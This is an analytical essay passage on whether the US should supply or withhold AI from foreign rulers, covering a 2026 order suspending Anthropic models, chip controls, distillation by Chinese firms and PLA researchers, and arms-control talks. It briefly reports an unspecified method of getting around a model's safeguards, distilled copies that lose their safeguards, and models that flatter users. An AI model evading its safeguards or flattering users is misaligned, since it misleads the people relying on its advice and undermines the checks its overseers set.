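On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut the models off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce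 Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, DW reports. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to require a licence again.

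The government didn't aim this order at a dictator, and it cut off Americans and allies too. But the order showed that Washington can cut every foreign government off from an American company's best models within hours.

Some countries rent their AI from foreign companies. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), an autocratic federation of monarchies, plans to have autonomous AI agents take over half of its federal government's operations within two years. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are to operate its largest AI data centre, in Abu Dhabi. A ruler who rents AI depends on foreign companies, which have less reason than his own engineers to join a palace coup but have to obey another government.

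The threat of losing access could deter an attack. In the earlier example, attacking with a 60 percent chance of victory was worth 45 to the ruler and peace was worth 40. Suppose losing his AI services would cost him L, and he expects the supplier to cut him off with probability r if he attacks. He stays at peace if

rL > 5

If L is 20 because AI runs half his ministries, a risk of a cut-off above 25 percent will deter him. If he keeps an open-weight model ready as a substitute and L falls to 4, even a certain cut-off would not deter him. He also has to believe that Washington would carry out the threat, and it may be reluctant to cut off a country that hosts American troops and buys American technology.

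An army can also depend on an American model without knowing it, and the threat of losing that model can't deter a ruler who doesn't know his army uses it. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic says one customer, which it considers likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uploaded surveillance data on one person from a system with hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. If this is accurate, a Chinese supplier gave military surveillance data to an American company.

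### Chip controls

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. McFaul and Bresnick defend these restrictions with evidence from PLA procurement documents. They argue that American chips help the PLA because Chinese companies use them to train models that the PLA can then adopt, and because the PLA also tries to buy the chips directly.

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are under export control, for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. In July 2024 a unit had asked to rent supercomputer time and required a supplier that could provide Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, though a request doesn't show that anyone delivered the hardware.

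Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons and doesn't need them to build its forces. The requests show that some units want the chips anyway, but not that the PLA would be much weaker without them. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't assess how many American chips the PLA uses. Many of the same documents require domestic technology, Beijing has told AI companies to use fewer foreign chips, and Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but tighter controls give Chinese companies another reason to improve their own chips.

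American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration made it possible to license exports of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100.

Chip controls are much more likely to slow projects that can take a lot of computing power, such as training a large model, watching millions of citizens or controlling thousands of drones, than to keep a ruler from consulting a model about a war. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes of memory if each takes one byte. The 16 H100 chips that one laboratory requested have 80 gigabytes each, or 1,280 in total, so they could run a full-sized adviser for a general staff. By comparison, DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips.

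### Copied and downloaded models

A country can also get around restrictions by using distillation to copy what American models can do. As Toner (2026) explained to a US Senate committee, distillation means training one model on answers generated by another. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic prohibits outsiders from distilling Claude.

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. These are Anthropic's own counts. China's government rejects the American accusations as "hegemonism", and Moonshot denies that it built its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

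Chinese military researchers also use American models' answers, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. The fuller Reuters text on MyJoyOnline describes a 2025 paper from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare. The unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The new model could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that monitors social media.

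Both American models were old and fairly weak by 2026. Other papers in the review describe shrinking image-recognition software to fit on drones, which doesn't require an American model. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed more than 60 of the papers, sees a systematic effort to copy Western models' reasoning for uses that include tactical decisions. But the examples Reuters describes are narrow tools, and none advises a leader on whether to fight.

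Anthropic warns that copying a model's abilities does not copy its safeguards. A copy could therefore make plans that the original would refuse to make. It would probably still flatter its users, because it learned from flattering answers.

Open-weight models make copying unnecessary for many purposes, because they are only slightly behind the best closed models. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 58, on the company Artificial Analysis's index of model abilities, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It is hard to convert a difference in scores into time, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. An army that takes a year to approve new software may be delayed more by its approval process than by relying on open-weight models.

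Nobody can recall a model after someone downloads it. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, the June order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing it but could not have disabled copies already downloaded abroad.

### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful because it rejected the most extreme form of automation, but it wasn't a treaty and had no inspections. It also didn't restrict AI advice, so a ruler could order a nuclear strike because a model recommended it, and the decision would still count as being under human control.

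On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. If one side's software wrongly flagged an exercise as an attack, the other side could use such a channel to explain quickly what its troops were doing, though a ruler who had decided to attack could use it to lie.

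Wider talks have concentrated on weapons that select targets themselves. In early September 2026, according to Arab News, 128 states meeting in Geneva agreed on a non-binding text in which they backed a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target people, and mandatory human supervision of the rest. The United States and Russia oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. Even a binding treaty on these weapons would not cover a ruler's private conversations with a model, which inspectors would have no practical way to monitor.

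Governments could more easily verify narrower promises. Two nuclear powers could describe to each other how a launch order passes from leader to crew, or promise not to attack each other's warning systems and watch for violations. These measures wouldn't improve the advice a ruler gets, but they could make it safer to act slowly when the advice is bad.

### Deny or supply?

The same AI model can both correct a ruler's estimate of his chances of winning and improve his plan of attack. Supplying him with good models could therefore strengthen his army, but withholding them could leave him with a home-built one that agrees with him.

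Suppose a ruler has probability m of being about to attack out of overconfidence. A better model would talk him out of it with probability a. If he is not about to attack, the model would make him strong enough to do so with probability b. Supplying it reduces the chance of war if

ma > (1 − m)b

If m is 0.2 and a is 0.3, the left side is 0.06. Supply is safer if b is 0.05, because the right side is then 0.04. If b is 0.10, the right side is 0.08 and denial is safer. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a or b. The rule also gives every war equal weight, but a stronger attacker may do more damage. That is a reason to prefer denial when the left and right sides are close.

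A ruler may never ask a foreign model the most important questions, which weakens the argument for supplying one. An army that considers outside models unsuitable for its source code is unlikely to give one its invasion plans. The army could run a model on its own network, but then the supplier couldn't monitor or withdraw it, and an aide could instruct it to agree with the ruler.

The argument that denying dictators access to American models leaves them with models that flatter them is also weak. The *AuAu* study found that a model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian it was, and standard models from many companies already flatter their users. China is building its own models whether or not it can buy American ones. Denial probably does more to isolate a small dictatorship that can't build a model, but even that regime can download one.

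A reasonable compromise is to restrict what adds most to military strength, such as large numbers of chips and help with weapons software, and to be more relaxed about ordinary models that summarise foreign news. This keeps some outside information available to a regime without giving its army everything it wants. The division is imperfect because a model that summarises foreign news can also summarise reports on a neighbouring country's defences.

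### Evidence that would favour one policy

Researchers could use the June order as a natural experiment by asking foreign governments and companies what they did during the 18 days of controls. If most waited and then returned to American suppliers, those suppliers have leverage. If many installed open-weight models or signed contracts with local companies, the order led them to depend less on Washington, and another threat would be less effective.

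To judge whether chip controls work, researchers would need to know what happened after the PLA published its requests. If suppliers failed to deliver controlled chips and projects stopped, the case for controls would be much stronger. If units received Huawei chips instead and finished on time, the controls mainly reduced Nvidia's sales. Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a server, so this evidence would have to come from delivery records, defectors or the suppliers themselves.

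The best evidence on whether to withhold AI from dictators would come from an exercise that separately measured how much it improves attack plans and how much it improves estimates of their success. Researchers could give retired officers a fictional attack to plan and assign them an American model, a downloaded open-weight model, a state-approved model or no model. The officers would estimate the attack's chance of success, and another team would then defend against each plan. If the best American model made the estimates much more accurate but hardly improved the plans, there would be a case for letting dictators have it. If the plans won more often and the estimates stayed too optimistic, governments would have good reason to withhold it.
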